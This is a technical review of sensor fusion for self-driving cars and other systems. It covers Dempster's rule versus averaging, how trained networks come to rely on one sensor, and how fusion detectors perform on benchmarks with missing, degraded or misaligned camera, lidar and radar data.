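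Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the matter by designing two circuits that drive the same three lights, with currents in the proportions of Zadeh's masses (using 0.9 and 0.1). With both circuits on, the proportions were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and they concluded that nature doesn't follow Dempster's rule. But currents that flow into the same light add up, so the wiring guaranteed an average, and the experiment is not evidence about what to believe when two sensors contradict each other.

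### A claimed resolution

The argument continues in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, where Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025) call the example a critical failure of evidence theory and claim that possibility theory resolves it. Possibility theory gives each option a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, with at least one option at 1. Their rule for combining two sources takes the smaller of the two degrees. They report a combined possibility of 1 for each doctor's favourite diagnosis and 0.01 for the tumour both doctors thought unlikely.

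Their own rule doesn't give that result. They state that the first doctor considers only meningitis possible, apart from a slight chance of a tumour, so concussion has a possibility of 0. The second doctor gives meningitis 0. Taking the smaller degree for each diagnosis gives 0 for meningitis and concussion and 0.01 for the tumour, and rescaling so that one option has a possibility of 1 makes the tumour certain again. The reported result would follow if each doctor considered the other's diagnosis fully possible, but that would remove the zeros, and without them Dempster's rule doesn't fail either. In their detailed treatment of the example, Bychkova and colleagues list the two doctors' assessments but never combine them.

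They advise designers to report K to the user as a sign of corrupt data or a faulty model. This recommendation is sound and doesn't depend on possibility theory. New adjustments to Dempster's rule continue to appear, such as the weighting by conflict and past experience in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026).

### When to multiply and when to average

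Tammet and colleagues take a more useful approach to the dispute by asking when each rule would be correct. Multiplying is right when both reports rest on independent evidence about the same case and start from the same prior, while averaging is right when only one report applies and nobody knows which. If one of the two sensors in Zadeh's example is broken, and it is equally likely to be either one, averaging gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, which is close to the result of discounting. Defenders of Dempster's rule assume that both sources work, while its critics seem to be thinking of a case like the broken sensor.

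Tammet and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing the wrong combination rule for two sources and a yes-or-no question. They used a logarithmic score on which always answering 50% gets zero. With independent evidence, multiplying scored 0.415 bits per question and averaging scored 0.326. When only one report applied, averaging scored 0.060 and multiplying scored -0.025, which is worse than ignoring both reports and answering 50%.

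A test that only counts correct decisions at a 50% threshold would not detect this, because the two rules always give results on the same side of 50%. But a car should brake for a pedestrian at a much lower probability. If one sensor gives 10% and the other 60%, averaging gives 35% and multiplying gives 14%, so a car that brakes above 20% would brake with averaging but not with multiplying.

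## How a trained network combines sensors and why it comes to lean on one

The designer of a traditional system has to choose between multiplying and averaging, each of which is right in some situations. Designers of a trained network don't make that choice. They decide where in the network the sensor streams meet, and training then adjusts millions of parameters to reduce the error on recorded scenes. Few of those scenes may include sensors that disagree.

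### From two sensors to one map

BEVFusion, a well-established detector for self-driving cars, combines cameras and lidar by middle fusion. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes how BEVFusion works and proposes a change to it.

The network first turns the camera images and the lidar points into features, using a separate encoder (itself a neural network) for each. It then places both sets of features on a shared grid that maps the surroundings from above, called a bird's-eye view. Each cell receives one list of numbers from the cameras and another from the lidar. Placing the lidar features is easy because every point comes with a position in space. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so the network has to estimate a distance before it can choose a cell.

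BEVFusion then joins the two lists in each cell end to end, which is called concatenation, and passes the result to a convolutional network. Each new feature depends on a small neighbourhood of cells. Leaving out the neighbours, it has the form

$$h = \varphi(a\cdot f_{\text{lidar}} + b\cdot f_{\text{camera}})$$

where the two f's are the lists, training sets the weights a and b, and φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layers turn these features into boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score.

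The neighbouring cells let the network correct small misalignments. Suppose the cells are half a metre wide and the distance estimated from the camera is 2 metres too short for a pedestrian. The camera features are then four cells away from the lidar features, and the network can learn that features this far apart often belong to the same person.

Essl and colleagues also tried combining the features by cross-attention. For each lidar cell, the network computes a query and compares it with a key from every camera cell. It then averages the camera features, giving more weight to those whose keys match, and adds the result to the lidar features:

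$$F = F_{\text{lidar}} + \gamma\, W_o\,\text{Attn}(W_q F_{\text{lidar}},\, W_k F_{\text{camera}},\, W_v F_{\text{camera}})$$

The W's are learned matrices, and γ is a single learned number between 0 and 1 that scales the cameras' whole contribution. With attention, a camera feature in the wrong cell can still reach the right lidar cell if their contents match. But standard attention rescales its weights to sum to one, so it returns an average of camera features even when none matches well. Rescaling removes the measure of conflict from Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule in much the same way.

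### What the network gains

A network like this doesn't need a table of error rates, a threshold for a validation gate or a separate step to match camera and lidar detections. It can also use evidence that late fusion would discard. A few lidar points and a dark smudge in an image may each be too weak to count as a detection, but if they fall in the same cells, the later layers can combine them into a confident detection.

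Essl and colleagues measured how much the second sensor adds on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. UniBEV is another camera-lidar detector. SB-BEVFusion is Essl and colleagues' version of BEVFusion. It averages the two sets of features, and they trained it on a mixture of examples with both sensors, only lidar and only cameras (a form of sensor dropout).

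| Sensors supplied | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.669 | 0.642 | 0.674 |
| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| Cameras only | 0.011 | 0.350 | 0.200 |

All three networks did best with both sensors. The single-sensor scores come from fused networks with one stream missing, though, and a detector built for lidar alone might score higher than 0.564. BEVFusion's gain of 0.105 from adding cameras therefore probably overstates their benefit. SB-BEVFusion's training included lidar-only input, so its gain of 0.029 is probably a better estimate. On the nuScenes detection score, a broader measure that also counts errors in properties such as position and size, adding cameras raised SB-BEVFusion's result by only 0.001. The comparison doesn't include a hand-written fusion rule, so it can't show how much learned fusion improves on one.

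### Weights that training leaves open

A much smaller network might estimate distance as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a camera reading and x₂ a radar reading. If both sensors were exactly right in every training scene, x₁ and x₂ were always equal, and any pair of weights that sums to 1 gave the correct output, so the training data don't determine which of these pairs the network learns. But if the camera later develops an error d, the output shifts by w₁d, so the effect of that error depends on which pair the network learned.

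The table gives the output of four such networks when both sensors read 40 metres, and when the camera reads 40 and the radar 60.

| Camera weight | Radar weight | Both read 40 | Camera 40, radar 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 40 | 42 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | −1 | 40 | 20 |

The last network places the pedestrian 20 metres closer than either sensor does, and it has a perfect training record.

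In this example, the weights' starting values determine which pair the network learns. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because the two readings are equal, both weights have the same effect, so they change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If they start at random values of 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3.

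Signal strength also matters. Suppose the camera's signal reaches this layer twice as strong as the radar's, and both weights start at zero. The camera's weight grows twice as fast, and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so the camera ends up providing 80% of the output even though the two signals contain the same information.

Noise in real sensors removes some of this freedom. If the sensors' errors are independent, inverse-variance weights give the smallest average error, so training in effect measures each sensor's accuracy. But it does so only in the training scenes, and a network trained by day may apply daytime weights at night. The preference for these weights can also be slight. If two sensors are each typically off by 0.1 metres, weighting them equally reduces the error to about 0.07 metres, only three centimetres better than relying on one. A larger network, sometimes using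 learned gates, can learn to change its weights with the conditions, but only if the training data include examples of when to do so.

### Kim and Ghosh's result

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse a more realistic version in which each sensor also measures something that the other doesn't. The target is

$$y = \beta_1\cdot z_1 + \beta_2\cdot z_2 + \beta_3\cdot z_3$$

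The first sensor provides z₁ and z₃, the second provides z₂ and z₃, and the β's are the true weights. A linear network has to weight z₁ by β₁ and z₂ by β₂, but it can split the weight on the shared z₃ between the sensors, using any g₁ and g₂ that satisfy g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Every such split gives exactly the right output on clean data.

Suppose β₁ and β₂ are 1, β₃ is 10, and the network has split β₃ into 1 for the first sensor and 9 for the second. An error of 1 in everything the first sensor measures shifts the output by 2, while the same error in the second sensor shifts it by 10.

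To protect against this, Kim and Ghosh minimise the worst case over single sensors. If random noise of variance σ² affects only the first sensor, the expected squared error is σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²), and for the second it is σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²). They prove that the split with the smallest worst case is

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert\beta_2\rVert^2-\lVert\beta_1\rVert^2}{\lVert\beta_3\rVert^2}\right)\beta_3, \qquad g_2 = \beta_3 - g_1$$

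as long as ‖β₁‖² and ‖β₂‖² differ by less than ‖β₃‖². The sensor whose separate part matters less takes more of the shared part, and if the difference is any larger, it takes all of it. For example, if the squared sizes of β₁, β₂ and β₃ are 1, 3 and 4, the first sensor should take three quarters of the shared part. Noise in either sensor then causes an error of 3.25σ². With an equal split, the errors would be 2σ² and 4σ².

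Ordinary least squares produces an equal split, as Kim and Ghosh acknowledge in a footnote, and an equal split is also best when noise affects both sensors at once. Their result shows that a model can score perfectly on clean data with dangerously unbalanced weights, but given the footnote, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such weights. It also shows that training against noise in all sensors together doesn't give the best protection against noise in a single sensor unless the two separate parts matter equally.

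For real networks, where nobody knows which parameters carry the shared information, the proposed training method alternates clean and corrupted examples. In each corrupted step, it adds noise to one sensor at a time, finds which case gives the largest error, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. A version that needs less computation corrupts the sensors in turn. Both versions were tested on AVOD, a camera-lidar detector, using cars in the KITTI driving dataset. The scores are average precision, in percent, for cars that KITTI classes as moderately difficult to detect.

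| Noise in training | Clean data | Noise in the more harmful sensor | Gap between the two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 |
| One sensor, worst case | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 |
| One sensor, in turn | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 |

The worst-case method recovered about two thirds of the loss. On clean data, its score fell by less than half a point for easy and hard cars but by 5.6 points for moderate cars, so Kim and Ghosh's claim that it preserves the original performance is true only for the easy and hard ones. Kim and Ghosh tested each network on the kind of noise they had used to train it, so the gains may be smaller for unanticipated faults.

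The second remedy changes the layer that combines the camera and lidar streams. AVOD normally averages each camera feature with the lidar feature in the same position, although the two may not describe the same thing. The replacement layer learns which features to mix and has a penalty that keeps the mixtures small. Without any noise in training, it raised the score under noise from 41.8 to 54.0, but the clean score was again about five points lower, at 67.7.

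### Fused networks that lose to one of their own streams

Relying mostly on one sensor can be correct, as it was in the earlier example where inverse-variance weighting gave the radar 99% of the weight. It becomes a problem, usually called modality dominance, when a network barely uses a sensor that could add useful information.

Researchers found early on that fused networks did worse than single-sensor ones even when no sensor was faulty. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in about 240,000 videos from the Kinetics dataset. The inputs were images, sound and optical flow, which records how each part of the image moves. The table gives the percentage of validation videos each network classified correctly.

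| Inputs | Fused network | Best single stream |
|---|---|---|
| Images and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (images) |
| Images and flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (images) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (images) |

This is catastrophic fusion without any fault or conflict. A fused network could always match its best stream by setting the weights for the others to zero, but training doesn't find that solution because the extra streams help on the training videos. The fused networks generally scored higher than the single-stream ones in training and lower on new videos, so they had overfitted, or learned patterns peculiar to the training set. Wang and colleagues identify two causes. Fused networks have more parameters to overfit with (nearly twice as many for images and sound as for images alone), and the streams overfit at different speeds, sound fastest, so no single training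 schedule suits them all. With standard protections against overfitting, the fused networks beat the image network by at most 0.3 points.

The proposed solution, Gradient-Blending, adds a separate classifier for each stream and adjusts how much each stream contributes to training. A stream's weight is proportional to G/O², where G is its improvement on held-out videos over some period and O is the growth in the gap between its training and held-out results. The formula resembles inverse-variance weighting, with overfitting in place of noise. If two streams improve equally but one overfits half as much, that one gets four times the weight. With regularly updated weights, the image and sound network reached 75.8% accuracy, so the sound did contain useful information.

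### How one sensor wins

Overfitting explains why adding a stream can hurt, but not why a network would fail to learn from a good one. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simplified network can fail in this way. The network has a one-layer encoder for each of two inputs and adds the encoders' outputs to choose between K classes. Each input is occasionally too weak to identify the class by itself, with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂.

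Trained on one input alone, the network learns it well and goes wrong on new data only when that input is too weak. With both inputs, it still reaches zero training error, but for each class it tends to learn from only one of them. Early in training, the strength Γ of the match between an encoder and the pattern it should detect grows at each step by an amount proportional to

$$\Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

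With q = 3, a match twice as strong grows four times as fast, so a small lead widens quickly instead of staying the same size as it did in the linear example. If two matches start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. By then the first input explains the training labels, and little error remains to drive learning from the second.

The winner depends on both the strength of the signals and the random starting values. A stronger signal is more likely to win, but Huang and colleagues show that even a much weaker one has some chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of classes that each input wins, the fused network's error rate on new data is about

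$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$$

This is an average of the two single-input error rates, so it can't be lower than the better one. Suppose the first input is too weak 2% of the time, the second is too weak 6% of the time, and the first wins 70% of the classes. The fused network is then wrong 3.2% of the time, compared with 2% for the first input alone. If the weak cases were independent, both inputs would be weak together only 0.12% of the time, so a network that used both properly could in principle do far better.

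Huang and colleagues overstate one part of the result. They prove that the losing encoder, used alone, has an error rate of at least 1/K, and describe this as almost random guessing, but random guessing among K classes has an error rate of 1 − 1/K. An encoder that failed on one class and learned the rest would have an error rate of about 1/K, though this is still far above μ. Their experiment with product images and descriptions does show real losses. For classes such as "fabric", an encoder trained on images alone had some success, while the image encoder from the fused network had none.

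In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) measured how much one input dominates the other. Their networks have a branch for each input, and the branches exchange information during processing. To test how much a branch depends on the other input, they replaced the information it receives from the other branch with that information's average over the training set, then measured how much accuracy the branch lost. In a network that recognises hand gestures, the branch for colour video lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth camera, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from the colour video. Wu and colleagues argue that a network relies on whichever input it can learn from fastest and then stops learning from the other.

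In what amounts to a test of the undetermined weights, they also gave both branches exactly the same input and trained many networks from different random starting points, with different learning rates. Many of these networks still relied heavily on one branch, and each branch was favoured about equally often. When the two inputs differed, the networks favoured one branch on average. Which sensor dominates is therefore partly predictable from the signals and partly due to chance in training, so two copies of the same design could respond differently to the same fault.

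The clearest harm appeared in a task from an existing synthetic dataset. Each example was a pair of images of a handwritten digit, one grey and one coloured. In training, the colour was almost enough to identify the digit, but in testing it was a poor guide. A network given only the grey image got 99.1% right, while one given both images got 45.3%. The second network did worse because it had learned to rely on the colour, even though the grey image was as informative in testing as in training.

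Wu and colleagues reduce the imbalance by monitoring how fast the network learns from each input. When the speeds differ too much, they temporarily replace the information from the favoured input with an average, so that the other branch has to learn from its own input. This raised the result on the digits to 91.0%. On the other two tasks the fused networks were already slightly better than the best single input, for example 79.8% against 77.6% for gestures, so dominance doesn't always lead to catastrophic fusion. Wu and colleagues also found that penalising the absolute size of the parameters, a common way to simplify a network, increased the imbalance. A possible reason, suggested by the small distance network, is that weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total absolute size as weights of 1 and 0, so this penalty doesn't favour using both inputs.

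Essl and colleagues' results from 2026 show the same pattern in a driving system. BEVFusion scored 0.011 with cameras alone, which is close to detecting nothing. Cameras naturally give less precise positions than lidar, but UniBEV reached 0.350 with them, so the images contained much more than BEVFusion could use without lidar. SB-BEVFusion reached 0.200 after only three rounds of training on the mixed examples. Essl and colleagues kept the encoders fixed in those rounds, so the improvement must have come from the layers after them. The score with both sensors didn't fall, which suggests that reducing dominance needn't cost as much clean accuracy as Kim and Ghosh's method did for moderate cars. (On the broader detection score there was a small loss, from 0.703 to 0.697.)

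### Five camera-radar networks under test

The camera becomes the dominant sensor when it is paired with radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests five published networks on nuScenes, disturbing one sensor at a time. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. The disturbances are fixed distortions, not attacks optimised against a particular network.

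There are eight for the camera. Three kinds of ordinary blur imitate dirt on the lens, four kinds of motion blur imitate the effect of someone disrupting the camera's stabiliser with sound, and an extra lens magnifies or shrinks part of the image. The table gives the results at the strongest setting, as mAP for the two detectors (higher is better) and mean absolute error for the three distance networks (lower is better).

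| Camera disturbance | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 0.473 | 0.83 | 2.04 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 | 1.91 | 10.53 | 4.68 |
| Median blur | 0.271 | 0.353 | 2.43 | 10.14 | 5.04 |
| Bilateral blur | 0.285 | 0.373 | 1.99 | 5.80 | 4.17 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 | 2.28 | 10.42 | 10.33 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.271 | 0.353 | 1.90 | 9.11 | 5.36 |
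| Radial motion blur | 0.271 | 0.354 | 2.85 | 9.86 | 6.05 |
| Rotational motion blur | 0.271 | 0.358 | 2.42 | 9.03 | 10.80 |
| Extra lens | 0.270 | 0.366 | 1.75 | 7.74 | 4.20 |

The radar disturbances cause distance errors of up to 200%, remove up to 70% of the points, or add up to 50% more points where there is nothing. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, a 200% error is 80 metres.

| Radar disturbance | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
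|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.88 | 2.04 | 2.26 |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 | 1.07 | 2.31 | 2.64 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 | 0.92 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
| 50% ghost points added | 0.372 | 0.537 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 2.29 |

CRN loses 25% of its mAP under strong camera blur and 8% when the radar distances are wrong by 200%. These losses are hard to compare because CRN's undisturbed score is 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but a different version of the network or different test scenes could be the reason. Three of the other networks also have different starting scores in the two tables. Only Cam&mmWave has the same score in both, so it gives the cleanest comparison. Strong Gaussian blur multiplies its error by 5.2, and the worst radar disturbance multiplies it by 1.13, so for this network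 at least, mismatched starting scores don't explain the difference between the sensors.

Moderate blur already causes much of the error. The paper reports that even the weakest vertical motion blur increases distance errors by 251% for Cam&mmWave (the most sensitive of the three), 104% for DORN, and 48% for RC-PDA.

The overall scores probably understate how much blur harms the detectors, because the researchers blurred only the front camera's images and nuScenes cars have six cameras. For nearly every kind of blur, RADIANT and CRN both level off at about 75% of their score without blur, although they are different designs. That pattern would result if about a quarter of the objects were in front of the car and both networks missed almost all of them. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give separate scores for the front view. If it is right, the radar did almost nothing to compensate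 for the blurred camera, even though it was working perfectly.

### Robustness or disuse

A network can be insensitive to radar errors either because it recognises and rejects bad radar data or because it makes little use of radar at all. In the small distance network, an error d in the radar shifts the output by w₂d. A tiny w₂ keeps that shift small, but it also makes the radar useless when the camera fails.

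The paper explains that the detectors usually propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only radar points that fit those proposals, so ghost points in empty places never reach the later stages. The networks also give low weight to radar points with low confidence. The paper treats this filtering as a strength and recommends something similar for cameras. But filtering radar by the camera's proposals works like a validation gate whose prediction always comes from the camera, so it will also discard a correct radar return from a pedestrian the camera has missed.

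CRN seems to use the radar to some extent, since wrong distances lowered its mAP by 0.045, while removing 70% of the points lowered it by only 0.016. If CRN had recognised distances that were wrong by 200% and discarded them, the loss should have been close to the loss from having no radar. That loss is unknown because the tests never remove the radar completely, and the last 30% of the points may matter more than the first 70%. Still, the results give little reason to think that CRN detects bad radar data reliably.

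The more natural explanation for RADIANT is that it makes little use of its radar. None of the radar disturbances lowered its score by more than 0.015 mAP, and adding 10% ghost points raised it from 0.380 to 0.386. CRN's score also rose, from 0.575 to 0.582. These false points can't contain useful information about the scene, so differences of this size are probably noise, and several of RADIANT's losses are no larger.

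The strongest evidence that these networks underuse radar comes from the camera tests, since a network that used radar well should have lost less when the camera was blurred. But the radar in nuScenes provides few points and may be too sparse to detect objects without a camera, so perhaps no network could have done better. UniBEV's score with cameras alone showed whether a network could have done better than BEVFusion. A similar check for radar would require training a detector on radar alone and comparing it with these networks on the scenes where the camera fails.

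## Missing, degraded and misaligned sensors

The most direct way to test whether a fusion network can use its radar is to switch off its camera. Engineers often run such tests because they need only a recorded drive, with zeros in place of one sensor's data. But a blank stream is an easy case, because it looks the same every time and the software can usually detect it. A degraded stream, full of blur or false returns, still produces features of the expected shape and can be wrong in many ways. A misaligned stream may have no faults by itself and cause errors only when the network combines it with another.

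A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of good results on the others. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested MoME, a camera-lidar detector trained to cope with sensor failures. On nuScenes it scored 0.712 mAP with undamaged data and 0.424 with the lidar removed. With moderate lidar crosstalk, where the sensor picks up pulses from other lidars, it scored 0.108, about a quarter of its score without lidar.

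Crosstalk doesn't destroy much information, since BEVFusion's published score falls only from 0.685 to 0.673. Thai and colleagues don't explain why MoME collapses. The collapse is a single result, and it may occur because the way the benchmark adds false points is incompatible with the way MoME prepares its lidar data. Still, the test without lidar didn't show that MoME might collapse under crosstalk.

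### Training with sensors removed

The usual preparation for a missing sensor is sensor dropout, which blanks whole streams at random during training. In the small distance network from the previous section, any camera and radar weights w₁ and w₂ that summed to 1 were perfect. Suppose training now supplies both readings, only the camera's, or only the radar's, equally often, with zero for a blank. The squared error is then proportional to

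$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + (w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2$$

The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 2/3. For a pedestrian at 40 metres, the network outputs about 53 metres with both sensors and about 27 with one. Dropout now determines the weights uniquely, but no fixed pair of weights is right both when the two sensors work and when either one works alone, so the network has to change its calculation when a sensor is missing.

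Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion with a form of sensor dropout. The model averages camera and lidar features when both are available, and when one sensor is missing, it passes the other's features through unchanged. A shared encoder then processes the result, so the same layers have to detect objects from camera features, lidar features or their average.

The same design gives the small network perfect scores on all three training cases. If the camera reads 40 metres and the radar reads 60, the network averages them and outputs 50 because both sensors are present. Dropout trained it to handle a reading of 40 alone or 60 alone, but no training example paired those two readings.

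### Why losing the lidar costs more

In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained a larger camera-lidar network using dropout with a probability of 0.15. The network keeps 87.9% of its nuScenes detection score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar. They argue that losing lidar lowers the score more because lidar supplies the geometry needed to place objects precisely, while cameras help to recognise them.

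The nuScenes benchmark counts a detection as correct only if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, with limits ranging from half a metre to four metres. A camera-based distance estimate that is 5% too long places a pedestrian at 40 metres two metres too far away, so the detection fails the tighter limits even if its label is right.

The detection score understates the asymmetry because half of it depends on properties such as size and speed, which are measured only for objects the network has found. MambaFusion keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The table compares it with other networks. Scores for SB-BEVFusion and BEVFusion come from Essl and colleagues, and the rest come from Thai and colleagues' compilation. MambaFusion's two single-sensor scores are calculated from the percentages above.

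| Network | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.669 | 0.616 | 0.000 |
| SparseFusion | 0.710 | 0.597 | 0.000 |
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| CMT | 0.703 | 0.617 | 0.383 |
| MoME | 0.712 | 0.632 | 0.424 |
| MambaFusion | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.504 |

All eight networks score between 0.56 and 0.65 with lidar only, but from zero to 0.50 with cameras only, so design and training must account for much of the asymmetry. TransFusion gets its candidate objects only from the lidar points, so without lidar it has none. CMT's training included examples with a missing sensor. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV does better than SB-BEVFusion because UniBEV uses attention to move camera features onto the map.

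### From missing data to bad data

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that adds ten kinds of damage to nuScenes, each at three strengths. Some affect only one type of sensor, such as darkness and overexposure for the cameras, or a reduction from 32 laser beams to 16, 8 or 4 for the lidar. Fog, snow and motion blur degrade both. The fog tests use the same visibility for the images and the lidar points, down to 50 metres at the strongest setting.

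Essl and colleagues tested SB-BEVFusion and competing models on five of the ten kinds of damage. The table gives the nuScenes detection score for each kind, averaged over its three strengths.

| Condition | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.697 |
| Cameras missing | 0.536 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| Lidar missing | 0.107 | 0.424 | 0.244 |
| Fewer lidar beams | 0.474 | 0.507 | 0.474 |
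| Fog | 0.530 | 0.531 | 0.534 |
| Motion blur | 0.585 | 0.537 | 0.591 |
| Spatial misalignment | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
| Frozen frames | 0.545 | 0.535 | 0.545 |

SB-BEVFusion scores 0.160 higher than BEVFusion when the cameras are missing and 0.137 higher when the lidar is missing, but only 0.005 higher on average across the five kinds of damage. It treats a foggy camera as present, so it averages in that camera's features at full weight.

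Essl and colleagues report that SB-BEVFusion keeps the largest share of its undamaged score, 76.8%, just ahead of UniBEV's 76.6%. But the scores in their table give 76.3% for SB-BEVFusion, which would put UniBEV first. Either way, such a small difference matters little in practice.

Training a network on degraded data doesn't prepare it for missing data. Thai and colleagues added small repair modules to MoME and trained only those modules on damaged images and lidar points. The score rose from 0.602 to 0.668 under strong sunlight and from 0.108 to 0.163 under crosstalk, but fell slightly, from 0.424 to 0.421, with the lidar removed. SparseFusion also performs better on degraded data than on missing data. It ranked second of five detectors on MultiCorrupt, and Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this ranking to its separate branches, which detect objects almost independently. However, MultiCorrupt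 never removes the lidar completely, and SparseFusion scores zero in another benchmark's test without lidar.

Tests with the same name can differ between benchmarks. With four lidar beams left, UniBEV's detection score on MultiCorrupt is 0.398, lower than its 0.424 with no lidar. On nuScenes-R, a benchmark of sensor failures, its published score with four beams is 0.561. The two benchmarks presumably remove the beams in different ways, so a claim that a model is robust to beam loss means little unless it names the benchmark.

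The effect of snow also varies widely. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C apply about twenty kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets. In simulated snow, BEVFusion loses 8% of its mAP on nuScenes-C, while the detector Focals Conv-F loses 60% of its average precision for cars on KITTI-C, falling from 0.859 to 0.346. Repairing only the camera features of Focals Conv-F raises its score to 0.547, so much of the harm must have come through the camera. However, the repair modules were trained on twelve families of image corruption and would probably help less with other kinds.

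### When one sensor would have been better

Catastrophic fusion is hard to see in most tables of results on corrupted sensor data, because they list only fused systems. Narayanan and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes-C also includes BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, and CenterPoint, which uses only lidar. The table gives mAP scores, and it repeats a single-sensor detector's score on clean data when the corruption doesn't affect its sensor.

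| Damage | Cameras alone | Lidar alone | FUTR3D | TransFusion | BEVFusion | MambaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.593 | 0.642 | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
| Snow | 0.057 | 0.559 | 0.527 | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.652 |
| Camera noise | 0.150 | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.746 |
| Lidar loses part of its view | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.263 | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.460 |
| Wrong motion compensation | 0.417 | 0.110 | 0.319 | 0.090 | 0.276 | 0.510 |

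Bad camera data does limited harm to the fusion detectors FUTR3D, TransFusion and BEVFusion. Only FUTR3D does worse than the lidar-only detector, in snow and under camera noise. The harm is much greater when the lidar data is bad. All three do worse than a camera-only detector when the lidar loses part of its view or when software wrongly corrects the lidar points for the car's own movement. With the wrong correction, TransFusion also does slightly worse than the lidar-only detector.

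These are different networks, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of fusion. A stronger camera detector than BEVFormer would make the fused systems look worse. But MambaFusion can be compared with itself. It scores 0.460 when the lidar loses part of its view, while the dropout figures imply 0.504 with no lidar at all. It seems to handle losing the lidar entirely better than losing part of its view, even though its learned gates are supposed to reduce the weight of unreliable data.

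Over all 21 kinds of damage, MambaFusion loses an average of 8.55% of its mAP, compared with 10.4% for BEVFusion and 8.58% for RoboFusion, an earlier detector designed for robustness. MambaFusion therefore scores higher than RoboFusion on damaged data almost entirely because it scores higher on undamaged data.

### Small errors of position

A misaligned camera can cause fusion errors even when its images are perfect. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which heat, vibration and stress on the mountings caused the calibration between cameras and lidar to drift by 0.5° to 2° in use. At 40 metres, a 1° error shifts a pedestrian's apparent position sideways by 0.7 metres, more than the width of a person.

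One test of misalignment changed the stated camera positions and left the lidar alone. An error of 1° and 10 centimetres lowered the detection score of an early version of MambaFusion from 0.732 to 0.679. The same error lowered the score of a version with an alignment module from 0.748 to 0.716. The module estimates the offset between the camera and lidar features and shifts them into alignment.

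Their figures imply that a 2° error causes a loss of about 0.094 without the alignment module, almost exactly what the finished system loses when all its cameras are missing. The two losses come from different versions of the network, but they suggest that a 2° error can cancel most of the benefit of having cameras. The module roughly halves the loss caused by the error.

MultiCorrupt's misalignment test causes much larger losses. BEVFusion's score falls from 0.703 to 0.584 at the mildest setting, where a fifth of the data are off by 1°. Beemelmanns and colleagues list this test among those that disturb the lidar data. If it moves the lidar points away from the labelled objects, a lidar-only detector would also lose accuracy, so the drop would not be due only to disagreement between the sensors.

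### Speech recognition when the video disappears

Catastrophic fusion is easy to test for in speech recognition, because sound alone is a natural baseline. In *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023) count a system as robust only if it never does worse than the same design trained on sound alone, and its results do not get worse when it receives more of the video. They measure performance by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

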